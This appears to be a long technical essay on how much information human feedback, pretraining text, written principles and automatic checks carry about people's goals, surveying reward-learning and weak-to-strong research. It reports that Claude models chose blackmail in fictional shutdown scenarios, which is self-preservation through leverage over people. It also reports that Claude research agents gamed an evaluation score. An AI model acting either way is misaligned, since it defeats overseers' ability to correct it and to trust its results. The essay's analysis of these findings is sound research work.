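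*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) applies the same inequality to the rater. In its model, a person's values shape a private judgement, which then shapes the feedback. The feedback can't carry more information about those values than either step lets through. The tighter limit can be the feedback format, as when a rater with good judgement has only two buttons to press, or the judgement itself, as when a confused rater writes long explanations.

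Cao derives an error floor from this, a loss that no learner can get below, however many labels of the same kind it receives. The theorem assumes that the total information the feedback carries about each target is fixed. That assumption suits a stream of tasks that each have their own target and limited feedback, but not thousands of labels about a single fixed θ, because the information in those can keep adding up. Any error floor in that case must have another cause, such as two goals that would lead the rater to give the same labels.

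### What pretraining adds to the limit

Language models see a great deal of text before they see any labels. If that text also depends on what people want, the limit has two terms:

I(θ; policy) ≤ I(θ; pretraining data) + I(θ; labels | pretraining data).

The second term is the information that labels add for a learner that already has the pretraining data. A set of n yes/no labels still adds at most n bits, but the total can now be far larger than n. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely goals and the pretraining text rules out all but four. The text has supplied 8 bits, and two perfect labels can supply the remaining 2. Without the text, two perfect labels would have left 256 possible goals.

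Pretraining can also make labels more informative. Consider again the rater who is equally likely to be always right or always wrong, and whose labels are useless on their own. If pretraining text reveals which kind of rater this is, a single label is enough to tell which of two goals is right. The text only has to describe the rater and needs no information about the goal. Ordinary writing contains a lot about how people judge things and where they go wrong.

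These are upper limits, so training may not extract the information or the policy may not act on it. A model that can state what people want carries information about θ even if it does something else.

### Knowing the goal and knowing the world

A policy needs knowledge of the goal and of how to achieve it, and the limit applies only to the first. "Win at chess" takes very few bits to specify, but playing well takes an enormous amount of knowledge about chess positions. A program can acquire that knowledge by playing against itself, without any more information about what its developer wants. Similarly, a rater who can recognise a success but couldn't produce one can train a policy that is more capable than the rater.

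In the classic example, from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to do a backflip. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, marked them as equal or declined to compare them. The robot then practised, using a reward model fitted to these choices. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, it could repeatedly do a backflip and land upright.

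Each comparison had four possible responses and so carried at most 2 bits. The 900 comparisons together carried at most 1,800 bits, about as much as 225 characters in a plain text file. That was enough to distinguish a backflip from the other things Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, might do. Hopper learned how to do one by practicing in the simulator, whose physics contains no information about which behavior people want. The team members who gave the feedback didn't have to write a reward function or work out how Hopper should move its joints.

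A learner can sometimes do better without more information about the goal. On eight standard robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues hid the real reward from the learner and found that training on 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on that reward. With 1,400 labels generated from the real reward, the learner did slightly better than when it received the reward directly, even though the labels can't have contained more information about the goal. The team suggests that the reward learned from the labels was easier to follow because it gave credit for behaviour that usually comes before success.

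The learner also needs a reward model that can represent what the labels convey. *Preference Transformer* (2023) taught Hopper to do double backflips from 300 human comparisons. A reward model that scored each moment separately failed, because counting rotations requires memory of earlier moments.

Making people the only source of information about the goal took deliberate work, even in a simulator. In the standard versions of the robotics tasks, an episode ended when the robot fell over, which hinted to the learner that falling mattered. Christiano and colleagues replaced these early endings with a penalty that the learner had to discover. In the Atari games, they hid the signals for losing a life. They also dropped the usual penalty on large torques, but they did this because a person watching a clip can't see torque. Practice can make a policy better at whatever the rater rewards, but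 can't teach it any part of the goal that never affects the labels.

### Text that people wrote

Pretraining text is the largest source of information about the goal besides preference labels, and it also comes from people. Millions of authors wrote it for their own purposes, often with more time and expertise than a rater has. If raters tend to prefer a confident wrong answer about medicine, pretraining text may still contain the right answer and many statements that people want doctors to tell the truth.

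Pretraining text also contains bad evidence about the goal. Anthropic found that models from its Claude 4 family sometimes chose blackmail in fictional scenarios where an AI agent was about to be shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this largely to a gap in the safety training, which consisted mostly of human feedback on ordinary chats and had no examples of a model using tools as an agent. They think the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories, much of which probably came from science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on 14 million tokens of new stories about well-behaved AIs significantly reduced the misbehaviour, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

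This is fairly good evidence that pretraining influences what a model does where labels are missing. It also shows that this influence can be harmful, so a developer can't add the pretraining term to the limit and assume it helps.

### Strong models with weak teachers

OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) tested how far a capable pretrained model can go beyond a poor source of labels. A small model took the place of the human rater and a larger model learned from its labels. The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

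PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the same student would score 90% with correct labels, the PGR is 0.5.

The students consistently did better than their teachers. With a training method that reinforced the student's own confident answers, GPT-4 learned from a teacher at GPT-2's level and came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks. The results were much worse on the task closest to preference training, predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, where simple training usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

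Pretraining has already taught the student a good deal about the task, and the teacher's labels mostly help it find the right task. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves that pretraining is necessary for weak-to-strong generalization in a simplified mathematical model, which represents pretraining as a search for the main directions of variation in idealised data. Its experiments follow reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness across hundreds of pretraining checkpoints.

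*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that in regression (predicting a quantity), under certain assumptions, the student beats the teacher by at least the amount they disagree. Suppose, for example, that the truth is a straight line and the student can only fit straight lines. If the teacher's answers scatter evenly around the true line, the student can't reproduce the scatter, so it recovers the line. But if the teacher's answers form a line with the wrong slope, the student copies that line exactly and does no better than the teacher.

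Raters' systematic errors are often more like the wrong slope, because a rule such as "prefer confident answers" is simple enough for a language model to learn easily. The 2025 paper also warns that a student trained for too long starts to fit the errors in the weak labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* raises a related worry about its own experiments: human errors may be easier for a pretrained model to imitate than a small model's errors, since it has read so many examples of human errors.

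In 2026 Anthropic gave the problem to Claude agents. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent a week improving four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a chat dataset. The agents reached 0.97 after another five days and cost about $18,000. The teacher and student were both small open Qwen models.

The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the agents had access to an evaluation server, which a developer with only human raters would lack. PGR compares the student's answers with correct ones, so each score from the server carried some information that the weak teacher's labels didn't, and a search over many methods could use it. Anthropic also found that the agents gamed the score in ways the team hadn't anticipated, and The Decoder reported that the gains vanished in production. The experiment shows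 that people had left a lot of room for improvement on this dataset, but it is weaker evidence that a model can recover the goal when nobody has the correct answers.

### Written principles

A developer can also write down what it wants. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave and explains why. This information also comes from people, but a written document has some advantages over labels. Anthropic could revise it over time, give reasons and cover situations that no rater would come across. Text can also carry more information. Shannon estimated that English carries roughly 1 bit per letter, so a thousand words could carry about five times the maximum for a thousand yes/no labels, though only part of that information would concern the goal.

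Kutasov and colleagues compared several ways of teaching such principles, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4. They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI declined to misbehave in scenarios very similar to the test, which reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Choosing the examples by their scores from the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even worse, apparently because those scores were a poor measure of how an AI should behave in these situations. When the examples also included the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%.

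In another, quite different dataset, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice that fitted the constitution. Training on about 3 million tokens of it matched the best results from a dataset 28 times as large that imitated the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit. The most important step was having Claude rewrite each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 times as high.

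Because of the data processing inequality, Claude's rewritten answers also can't contain more information about the goal than the constitution, the original answers and Claude's training combined. But they can make that information much easier to learn from, as the learned reward did for the simulated robots.

A model can learn the text of the principles without adopting them. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and found that those with better factual recall of it tended to behave better on the blackmail test. In the best case, training on documents and stories together reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. But the models still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what "you" think, which suggests they hadn't fully taken on the character in the documents.

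Anthropic's later assessment was more cautious. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since the 2026 experiments also found that training directly on cases like the test did little for behaviour elsewhere. The experiments' successes show that some written material can have wide effects, but not that a developer can count on this or predict which parts of a document a model will act on.

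### The state in which people have left the world

People also reveal preferences through what they have already done. Rohin Shah and colleagues, in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), imagine a robot that starts work in a room with an intact vase in the middle of the floor. Someone has lived there for a long time and has evidently walked around the vase, so the robot can infer without being told that they probably want it intact.

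Their method considers each possible goal, works out what a person with that goal would have done in the past, and calculates how likely the present state would then be. Suppose a person who didn't care about vases would have knocked this one over 80% of the time, and a person who did care would never have done so. The intact vase is then five times as likely if the person cares about vases. If the vase stood in a corner that nobody walks through, it would be intact under either goal, so it would carry no information about which goal the person has. Shah and colleagues tested a case like this in a small simulated room, and their method failed to learn that the vase mattered.

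This source still depends on people's choices, though not on raters. To use it, a learner also needs a good model of what people could have done. For example, a river may be polluted because people couldn't agree on how to clean it up. A learner that assumed people had got what they wanted would conclude that they liked pollution.

### Rewards from automatic checks

Automatically checked rewards seem to depend least on people. A program either passes its tests or fails them, and a proof checker can verify a proof that no rater has time to read. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) makes this point about safety benchmarks, where "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works".

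The independence concerns the world more than the goal. Once somebody has fixed a check, its verdict on a given output no longer depends on what that person wanted. The verdicts can teach the policy which programs pass, but they add nothing about whether passing is what matters:

I(θ; verdicts | check, outputs) = 0.

Information about θ enters when someone chooses the check. Suppose a developer tests a sorting program on lists of numbers, but the users also need it to keep tied entries in their original order. A million successful runs on lists of numbers won't reveal that requirement. Still, a person who can state a requirement can use the check to train a policy on outputs they couldn't judge themselves.

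A well-chosen check can capture more of the goal than the cases it contains. Chen and colleagues had AI agents develop training methods for ten problems, including deception and sycophancy, and scored the methods on public benchmarks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But the people who designed the benchmarks had already decided what should count as deception. A policy can also exploit a gap between a check and its purpose, as the agents that gamed Anthropic's weak-to-strong score did.

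The premise that the human is the only source is therefore false if "the human" means the raters, but close to true if it means people in general. The distinction matters because different human sources can make different errors. Suppose a rater and a written rule each indicate the right one of two equally likely goals 90% of the time. Together they provide 0.74 bits of information about the goal if their errors are independent, but only 0.53 bits, the same as either alone, if they always make the same errors. A constitution therefore adds less information when the people who wrote it share the raters' blind spots.

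### Whether people have a settled goal

All of these calculations assume a definite θ. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong objects that people may not have one. They may instead have many partial mental models, with clear preferences about familiar situations and no settled view of how these fit together. Suppose an AI asks someone what they really want, and they answer "money" and stand by it when asked if they are sure. An AI that assumes people know their own goal has little reason to ask anything else, but one that allows for partial models would ask about unusual cases, such as having a fortune and nothing to spend it on.

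*Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) cites research showing that the wording of a question, people's surroundings and their past behaviour can all influence the preferences they state. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a brief answer when the instructions mention busy readers, but only 40% do when the instructions mention careful readers. Collecting more labels would make both percentages more precise, but it wouldn't establish which wording brought out the raters' real preference, or whether they had one.

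One reply is to define θ as what people would judge on reflection. The best-known version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. Some researchers find the idea definite enough to use in comparisons. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, for example, evhub (2025) considers whether the extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus would be preferable to that of a median human, and calls it "a pretty close call".

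This definition makes the information theory meaningful again, because θ becomes a fact about people even if nobody knows it. But we can no longer assume, as the assistance game does, that the human knows θ from the start. A rater's label now records a present judgement, which is only evidence about a later, better one. If every rater would change their mind about a question after an hour's thought, ten thousand quick labels will mostly measure the view they would abandon.

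The reply also works only to the extent that reflection leads to one answer. Someone might reach different conclusions about the treatment of animals after hearing the same arguments in a different order. A developer could specify how the reflection should go, but that would be a choice about values, and the developer would need some basis for it.

The problem is probably much worse for some questions than for others. After almost any reasonable process of reflection, people would reject an assistant that blackmails an engineer, so a rater who approved of the blackmail would be wrong. But whether an assistant should first comfort a grieving user or correct a small factual mistake may have no single answer, even on reflection, and in that case there is no true value against which to judge a rater's label.

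## Which goals a learner cannot tell apart from the labels alone

A rater with a settled goal can still give labels that fit several goals equally well. A goal is identifiable from a kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine it uniquely. Random error averages out in unlimited data, so any remaining uncertainty comes from how raters' choices depend on the goal. More labels of the same kind can't remove that uncertainty.

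Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, formalise this idea by treating a source of data as a function f that takes a reward function R and returns everything an observer with unlimited data would know. For preference labels, f returns the exact rate at which raters pick each output over each other output. If f gives the same result for two reward functions, no learner can use that source to tell them apart.

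Some of these ties are harmless. If two reward functions lead to the same best policy, a developer who only wants that policy can use either. In general, a source f is good enough for a purpose g, such as computing the best policy, when

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

### Raters who follow the Bradley-Terry rule

In the most favourable case, raters see everything the system does and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with true value as the hidden score. Skalse and colleagues work with trajectories, which are complete courses of behaviour. The return G of a trajectory is the total reward along it, with later rewards counting for less. For a chatbot, a trajectory can be a single answer. If β measures how consistently raters favour the better trajectory, they pick A over B with probability P = σ(β(G(A) − G(B))). Two lines of algebra recover the returns:

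log(P / (1 − P)) = β(G(A) − G(B))

G(A) = G(B) + (1/β) log(P / (1 − P))

A learner can therefore choose any trajectory B as a reference, measure how often raters prefer every other trajectory to it, and calculate every return up to one unknown constant, G(B). Adding the same constant to every return doesn't change which policy is best, and the same is true of a reward model's scores.

Labels that compare whole trajectories don't determine how the reward is divided among the steps. Suppose a reward function adds a point for entering a room and subtracts a point for leaving it. Without discounting, these cancel out over any trip that starts and ends outside the room. Such changes, called potential shaping, never affect the best policy. Skalse and colleagues prove that if raters also compare fragments of behaviour, down to a single step against no step at all, their choices determine the reward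 of every step that is possible in the training environment.

If raters have only compared chat answers, their labels don't constrain at all the value of actions that were impossible in training, such as deleting a file. A developer who later gives the model access to files is relying on however the model happens to extrapolate.

Demonstrations leave even more of the goal undetermined when the environment changes. Suppose an expert always sends a delivery robot down a route that reaches the customer 90% of the time and ends in a ditch 10% of the time. The expert's behaviour depends only on the route's average value. An average of 0.8 could mean that delivery is worth 1 and the ditch −1, or that both are worth 0.8. In a new town where the robot ends up in the ditch half the time, the route is worth 0 with the first pair of values and 0.8 with the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when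 the odds change, a reward function that fits such demonstrations perfectly can imply any average value. Asking raters to compare a clip of a delivery with a clip of the ditch would show which pair of values is correct.

The algebra also assumes that the learner knows β. If it doesn't, the labels fix only the product of β and the return, so the learner knows the returns only up to a scale factor. Changing the scale doesn't affect which policy has the highest expected return, but it does affect training with a KL penalty. If raters are twice as consistent as the learner assumes, the learned rewards are twice as large, which has the same effect as halving the penalty τ.

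Perfectly consistent raters would reveal less than noisy ones, because their choices show only the order of the outputs. Suppose an excellent answer is worth 1, a useless answer 0 and a safe answer something in between. A model can give the safe answer or attempt one that turns out excellent half the time and useless half the time. It should give the safe answer if that is worth 0.6 and make the attempt if the safe answer is worth 0.4. Perfectly consistent raters would rank the three answers the same way in both cases. Bradley-Terry raters with β = 1 would prefer the safe answer to the useless one 65% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second, so enough labels would reveal the difference.

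If raters' mistakes follow a particular pattern, unlimited comparisons are enough to find the best policy for the environment in which the raters made the comparisons. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people are unlikely to follow any assumed model of raters exactly, and they leave the effect of a wrong model to future work.

### When the learner doesn't know how raters choose

Without a rater model, the learner has to infer both what people want and how their choices relate to it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that a learner can't separate the two from behaviour alone. It describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the person's behaviour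 perfectly still knows only p(R), the planner's output.

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects them. A trivial example is the planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward. Another example reverses everything. For a planner p, define −p as the planner that does with each reward function what p does with its opposite. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R).

If p is perfectly rational, −p is perfectly anti-rational. A person who wants R and pursues it flawlessly behaves, in every situation, exactly like a person who wants −R and always chooses the worst option for getting it. Observing more situations therefore doesn't help a learner tell them apart.

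Preference labels are also behaviour, so the argument applies to them. In the Bradley-Terry formula, replacing the true value R by −R and β by −β leaves every probability unchanged. A more realistic problem is that raters may be biased. Their choices determine their approval U, the sum of R and some bias b, so any R reproduces the labels exactly if b = U − R.

Take the earlier example of raters who pick a cautious correct answer over a confident wrong one only 38% of the time. At least four accounts of these raters fit the data equally well:

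| Account | What people value | How raters choose |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Accuracy | They favour what they value, but unwittingly give confidence a bonus |
| Literal | Accuracy, and confidence even more | They favour what they value |
| Reversed | Inaccuracy | They favour what they don't value, and give confidence the same bonus |
| Indifferent | Nothing | They have a fixed habit of picking these answers at these rates |

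Standard preference training adopts the literal account.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the person's behaviour, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than that behaviour. The indifferent account and an account in which people value doing exactly what they do both need little more than a description of the behaviour, so they are among the simplest that fit. The reversed account is only a couple of minus signs longer than the intended one, so simplicity can't separate those two either.

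The argument depends somewhat on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the intended account has a very short description. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language that expresses basic operations, such as negation and taking a maximum, in short programs. They conjecture, but don't prove, that the intended account is more complex than the others, and they support this with examples of how messy human bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what people want would have to include the size of such effects.

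A wrong account of how people's goals lead to their choices can cause large losses. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to a machine that knows nothing about the planner, the process that turns a person's goal into behavior. They show that, whatever policy the machine follows, some reward function fits the evidence and makes that policy's loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

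Few people would take the reversed account seriously. A learner can rule it out by assuming that raters usually pick the better of two answers. Armstrong and Mindermann call premises like this, which observation can't establish, "normative assumptions". They point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so people must already share many such assumptions.

Pretraining text contains plenty of these judgements, which is one reason it can make labels more informative. But writing is also behaviour, so a learner that reads "people trust confident speakers too much" has to assume that people describe their own mistakes fairly accurately. That assumption is reasonable, and much weaker than assuming that raters make no systematic mistakes, but the learner can't prove it from the text.

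### The easy goal inference problem

Paul Christiano, the first author of the backflip study, reaches a similar conclusion informally in his essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He supposes that we have a computer with unlimited speed and memory, and a table listing what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The problem is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He calls this problem easy because it removes the practical limits on data and computing power, but he considers it completely unsolved.

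Predictive accuracy, the usual test for choosing between models in machine learning, is the wrong test here. A perfect model of a person's behaviour lets a machine imitate that person, but doing better than the person requires identifying which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Christiano writes, "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair." Christiano also does not expect a search for whatever the human brain is optimising to help, since the answer is most likely something like reproductive success.

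Comparisons partly overcome this limit, as the backflip showed, but the same problem then arises with the reward model. However accurately it predicts approval, the developer can't tell from that accuracy which approved answers are wrong.

Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave roughly rationally. Designing a city or running a company probably isn't such a domain. Preference training for language models uses a single error model for both kinds of task.

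### Learning the biases from data

Some researchers have tried to infer people's biases along with their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work that looks for specific biases, such as short-sighted planning or overvaluing immediate rewards. This can succeed if the researcher has listed the right biases. A more flexible approach uses a neural network to learn the planner itself, but it must also assume that people are close to noisily rational, so the network starts from a noisily rational model and adapts. It must further assume that the learner can study how people act on some tasks whose rewards it already knows.

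The second assumption has a counterpart in preference training. Suppose a developer shows raters pairs of equally good answers, one cautious and one confident, and they pick the confident one 82% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, confidence adds 1.5 to an answer's score. If raters later pick a cautious answer over a confident one only 38% of the time, their choices imply that the cautious answer scores 0.5 lower. Correcting for the 1.5 bonus puts the cautious answer ahead by 1, which is the true gap.

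This correction uses information that the labels don't contain. Somebody had to know that the first answers were equally good, and the developer has to assume that confidence has the same effect on questions where nobody knows the answer. That assumption is hardest to check where the correction matters most, because raters may well rely more on confidence when they understand less.

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, say that attempts to learn human biases from data have had mixed results. (A Boltzmann distribution over two options gives the Bradley-Terry rule.) They also discuss a benchmark with simulated raters who make systematic mistakes, skip pairs that are very similar and give too much weight to whatever they saw last. They consider it a step forward, but note that it uses no human data and doesn't draw on the psychology of bias. They think a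 good rater model must vary between people, between situations and over time. That is probably right, but each addition also gives the learner more ways to explain the same labels, so a more realistic rater model may well make the goal harder to identify.

### A bound for two goals with the same labels

A set of raters is target-blind for two goals if their labels have the same distribution under both. Any method that learns only from these labels then has an expected error of at least D/2 under at least one of the goals, where D is the share of prompts on which the goals have different right answers.

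The proof has three steps.

1. Take any policy. On a prompt where the goals disagree, its answer is wrong under at least one of them. So its error rate under the first goal plus its error rate under the second is at least D.
2. The policy depends on the labels, and perhaps on some random choices in training. The labels have the same distribution under both goals, so the trained policy does too. Averaging over the possible policies, the expected error under the first goal plus the expected error under the second is still at least D.
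3. If two numbers add up to at least D, they can't both be below D/2.

The number of labels appears nowhere in the proof, so the result holds for ten labels and for ten billion.

Suppose two goals disagree on 10% of prompts. A policy that always follows the first goal makes no errors if that goal is right and errs on 10% of prompts if the second is right. Choosing which goal to follow by coin toss gives an expected error of 5% in either case, and no method can guarantee a lower one.

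Suppose raters always recognise the right answer on 90% of prompts. The other 10% are questions about drug interactions, each with two plausible answers, and raters pick between them at random. These raters are right 95% of the time, which would look excellent in an audit. But if one goal counts the first answer to each of those questions as right and another counts the second, the labels can't separate the two goals. Whatever a learner does, it will be wrong on average on at least 5% of prompts under one of them. Labels also fail to separate some goals when raters never see some of what a model did, or when the labels reflect what caught raters' attention instead of what they value.

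The floor rules out a guarantee of lower error based on the labels alone. It applies to the worst case, so it doesn't predict how often a given model will be wrong. If other evidence makes the first goal 90% likely, a model that follows that goal has an expected error of 1%.

It also requires the two distributions to match exactly. If they differ slightly, the bound becomes

(D/2) × (1 − TV),

where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of the whole set of labels. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if a single look at the labels always reveals which goal is right. Suppose that on the disputed questions, raters favour a certain kind of answer 51% of the time under one goal and 49% under the other. With D at 10%, a hundred labels on those questions leave a floor of about 4.2%, and ten thousand reduce it to about 0.2%. A slight lean in the right direction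 is therefore enough, given plenty of labels. With no lean at all, the floor stays at 5%.

### Measuring the floor for a language-model judge

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to label outputs, and their instructions to these judges can be ambiguous. *NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026) turns the two-goal bound into a test for such a judge. NL stands for "natural language" and PAC for "probably approximately correct", a classical theory of learning from examples.

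In one of the paper's examples, the judge is told to label comments as toxic or safe, and the instruction doesn't mention sarcasm. The developer may want to catch any personal attack or only literal insults. The comment "That was a brilliant move, genius" is toxic on the first reading and safe on the second. The judge receives only the instruction and the comment, so its labels are the same whichever reading the developer intended, which makes it target-blind for these two readings. Human raters working only from equally vague guidelines would have the same limitation.

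Anahtarci uses the judge's probabilities to estimate how often the right label is open to doubt. A label is admissible for an input if the judge gives it at least some threshold probability, such as 20%. The share of inputs with two or more admissible labels then takes the place of D. If a learner can't tell from the labels which admissible label is right, it can't guarantee an error rate below half that share. This floor rises with the number of admissible labels, because when there are k of them, the best strategy is to pick one at random, which is wrong with probability 1 − 1/k. If 10% of inputs have three admissible labels each and the rest have one, the floor is 6.7%.

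The test needs only a sample of inputs, not their correct answers. Anahtarci ran it on Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model, with 100 inputs per task. With the main moderation prompt and a threshold of 20%, both labels were admissible for 29% of the inputs. Subtracting a margin of 12 percentage points for sampling error and halving the result gives a floor of 8.4%, with 90% confidence. The floor was also above zero at every other threshold tested up to 30%. On two control tasks with exact rules, the floor was zero, as it should be.

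A paraphrase of the moderation prompt also gave zero. The task was no clearer, but the judge now put nearly all of its probability on one label. An ambiguity can therefore go undetected when the judge is confident, and Anahtarci warns that a result of zero doesn't show that the instruction is clear.

A judge may also make the opposite mistake and split its probability because a case is hard, even when the instruction has only one sensible reading. The set of admissible labellings also includes some that follow one reading for one comment and another for the next, which no developer would intend. Anahtarci tested whether the floor carried over to two coherent readings, each written out as an extra clause in the prompt, and found that it didn't. The labels these readings produced fell outside the admissible set too often, and the theorem allowed the two floors to differ by as much as 0.49,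 which is almost no constraint.

The method also needs access to the judge's probabilities. With only three sampled answers per input, it certified nothing, and Anahtarci estimates that a useful result would take about 877. The test assumes, without checking, that the judge is target-blind. The 8.4% therefore describes one model with one prompt, and isn't an estimate of how ambiguous people would find the task. It is still a useful warning, because when the floor is real, the developer should clarify the instruction or find evidence about the intended reading instead of paying for more labels.

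### A bound that shrinks when it shouldn't

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, reaches a more hopeful conclusion about systematic error, in which the damage shrinks as the learner asks more questions. The setup has two possible worlds, + and −. They have the same rewards except on a set of hard prompts, which make up a share α of the total. On those prompts, raters favour the truly better answer with probability ½ + ε in world + and ½ − ε in world −. On all other prompts, their labels are coin tosses. Let γ be the average value at stake on the hard prompts. Gaikwad proves that after n questions, the learner's worst-case loss is at least

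(γ/4) · exp(−nακ), where κ = 4ε · atanh(2ε).

With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, this falls from 0.25γ before any questions to about 0.004γ after 1,000. In the paper's remedy, something flags the hard prompts, and the learner concentrates its questions there and takes a majority vote to find out which world it is in. For the same α and ε, by the formula, reducing the loss to 1% of γ takes about 4,600 questions.

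In the paper's synthetic test, the rewards and the raters' bias change together between world + and world −. Each hard prompt has two possible answers, and the better one in world + is the worse one in world −. If answer A is better in world +, raters there pick it with probability ½ + ε. In world −, answer B is better, but raters pick it with probability ½ − ε, so they still pick A with probability ½ + ε. The labels therefore have the same distribution in both worlds.

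The proof incorrectly measures how different the labels are. It compares a probability of ½ + ε with one of ½ − ε, but these are the probabilities that a label is correct. The learner observes only which answer the rater picked, not whether the label is correct, and the rater's picks have the same distribution in both worlds.

The published lower bound is true but far too weak. By the two-world argument, the worst-case loss is at least γ/2 however many questions the learner asks. Taking a majority vote does not help, because with ε = 0.1 the learner should expect 60% of raters to pick A in both worlds. Flagging the hard prompts shows where raters may be biased, but not in which direction. Gaikwad describes how to simulate the two-answer case but reports no results. In a simulation, the learner would have done no better than chance at telling the worlds apart.

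One repair is to let the rewards differ between the worlds while raters favour the truly better answer in both. The labels then differ, and both the shrinking bound and the majority vote make sense. But raters who are usually right make only random errors, so the repaired result is about how many labels it takes to average out noise on rare prompts.

Adding a third answer can let the learner distinguish the two worlds in the original setup. Suppose that on the hard prompts A is best in one world and B is best in the other, but C is worst in both. The learner can then ask raters to compare A with C. They will pick A 60% of the time in world + and 40% of the time in world −, so a hundred such labels would identify the world correctly about 98% of the time. This works because the learner already knows that A is better than C, so it can use the labels to find out whether raters tend to pick the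 better answer or the worse one.

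## How much one comparison reveals about the goal

A flawless label can carry a full bit of information about the goal, but labels carry no information about which of two goals is right if they have the same distribution under both. Most labels fall in between, partly because people don't always agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. If each person picks the answer they really prefer with some fixed probability, that probability must be about 80%, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Each label then carries 0.28 bits about the person's preference.

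The same 68% could come from people who always repeat their choice on 36% of the pairs and toss a coin on the rest. Extra labels would soon reveal an 80% rater's preference on every pair, but they would never reveal a preference on the coin-toss pairs. The benefit of more labels therefore depends on how much information each one carries and how this varies from pair to pair.

### The attention-scaled channel

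Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, treats the rater as a noisy channel whose strength depends on how closely the rater examines each pair. The model takes its inspiration from rational inattention, a theory in economics which assumes that attention is costly and that people acquire information only while it is worth the cost. Let ω be all the evidence relevant to a comparison, such as whether a study cited in one of the answers exists. The rater chooses how the label a should depend on ω, so as to maximise

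E[u(a, ω)] − κ · I(ω; a).

Here u is the rater's payoff by the standard the developer intended, I(ω; a) is the mutual information between the evidence and the label, and κ is the effort required per unit of information. A rater who checks every citation makes the label depend closely on the evidence, but this takes effort. The solution is easiest to write in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which are 0 when p is 50% and about 1 when p is 73%. When the best strategy leaves both labels possible, the log-odds of picking one answer over the other equal a constant, which is the rater's leaning before looking at the evidence, plus 1/κ times the difference in payoff. The evidence therefore affects the label less when κ is larger.

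Xing then adopts a simpler and more general formula for each pair:

log-odds of picking A over B = η + β · Δ.

Δ is the true difference in value between A and B, meaning the difference the rater would find after taking in everything relevant. The attention β is zero or positive. The default η covers anything that pushes the choice one way regardless of true value, such as the order of the answers, their format or how confident they sound. Economic theory motivates this formula but doesn't fully imply it. In practice β also reflects skill, tiredness and knowledge, so the results apply no matter why a rater's choices respond weakly to true value.

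The Bradley-Terry model is the special case with no default and the same attention for every pair. Suppose A is truly better than B by 2. With attention 1 and no default, raters pick A 88% of the time. With attention 0.1, they pick A 55% of the time. If B also sounds more confident, which sets the default to −0.5, they pick A 43% of the time.

### Close pairs and hidden differences

When raters split almost evenly, a Bradley-Terry learner infers that the two answers are almost equally good. In Xing's model, the pair may be "hard because close", meaning the answers have similar value, or "hard because hidden", meaning one is much better but the reason is difficult to see. For example, a true difference of 0.1 at attention 1 and a true difference of 10 at attention 0.01 both lead raters to pick the better answer 52.5% of the time.

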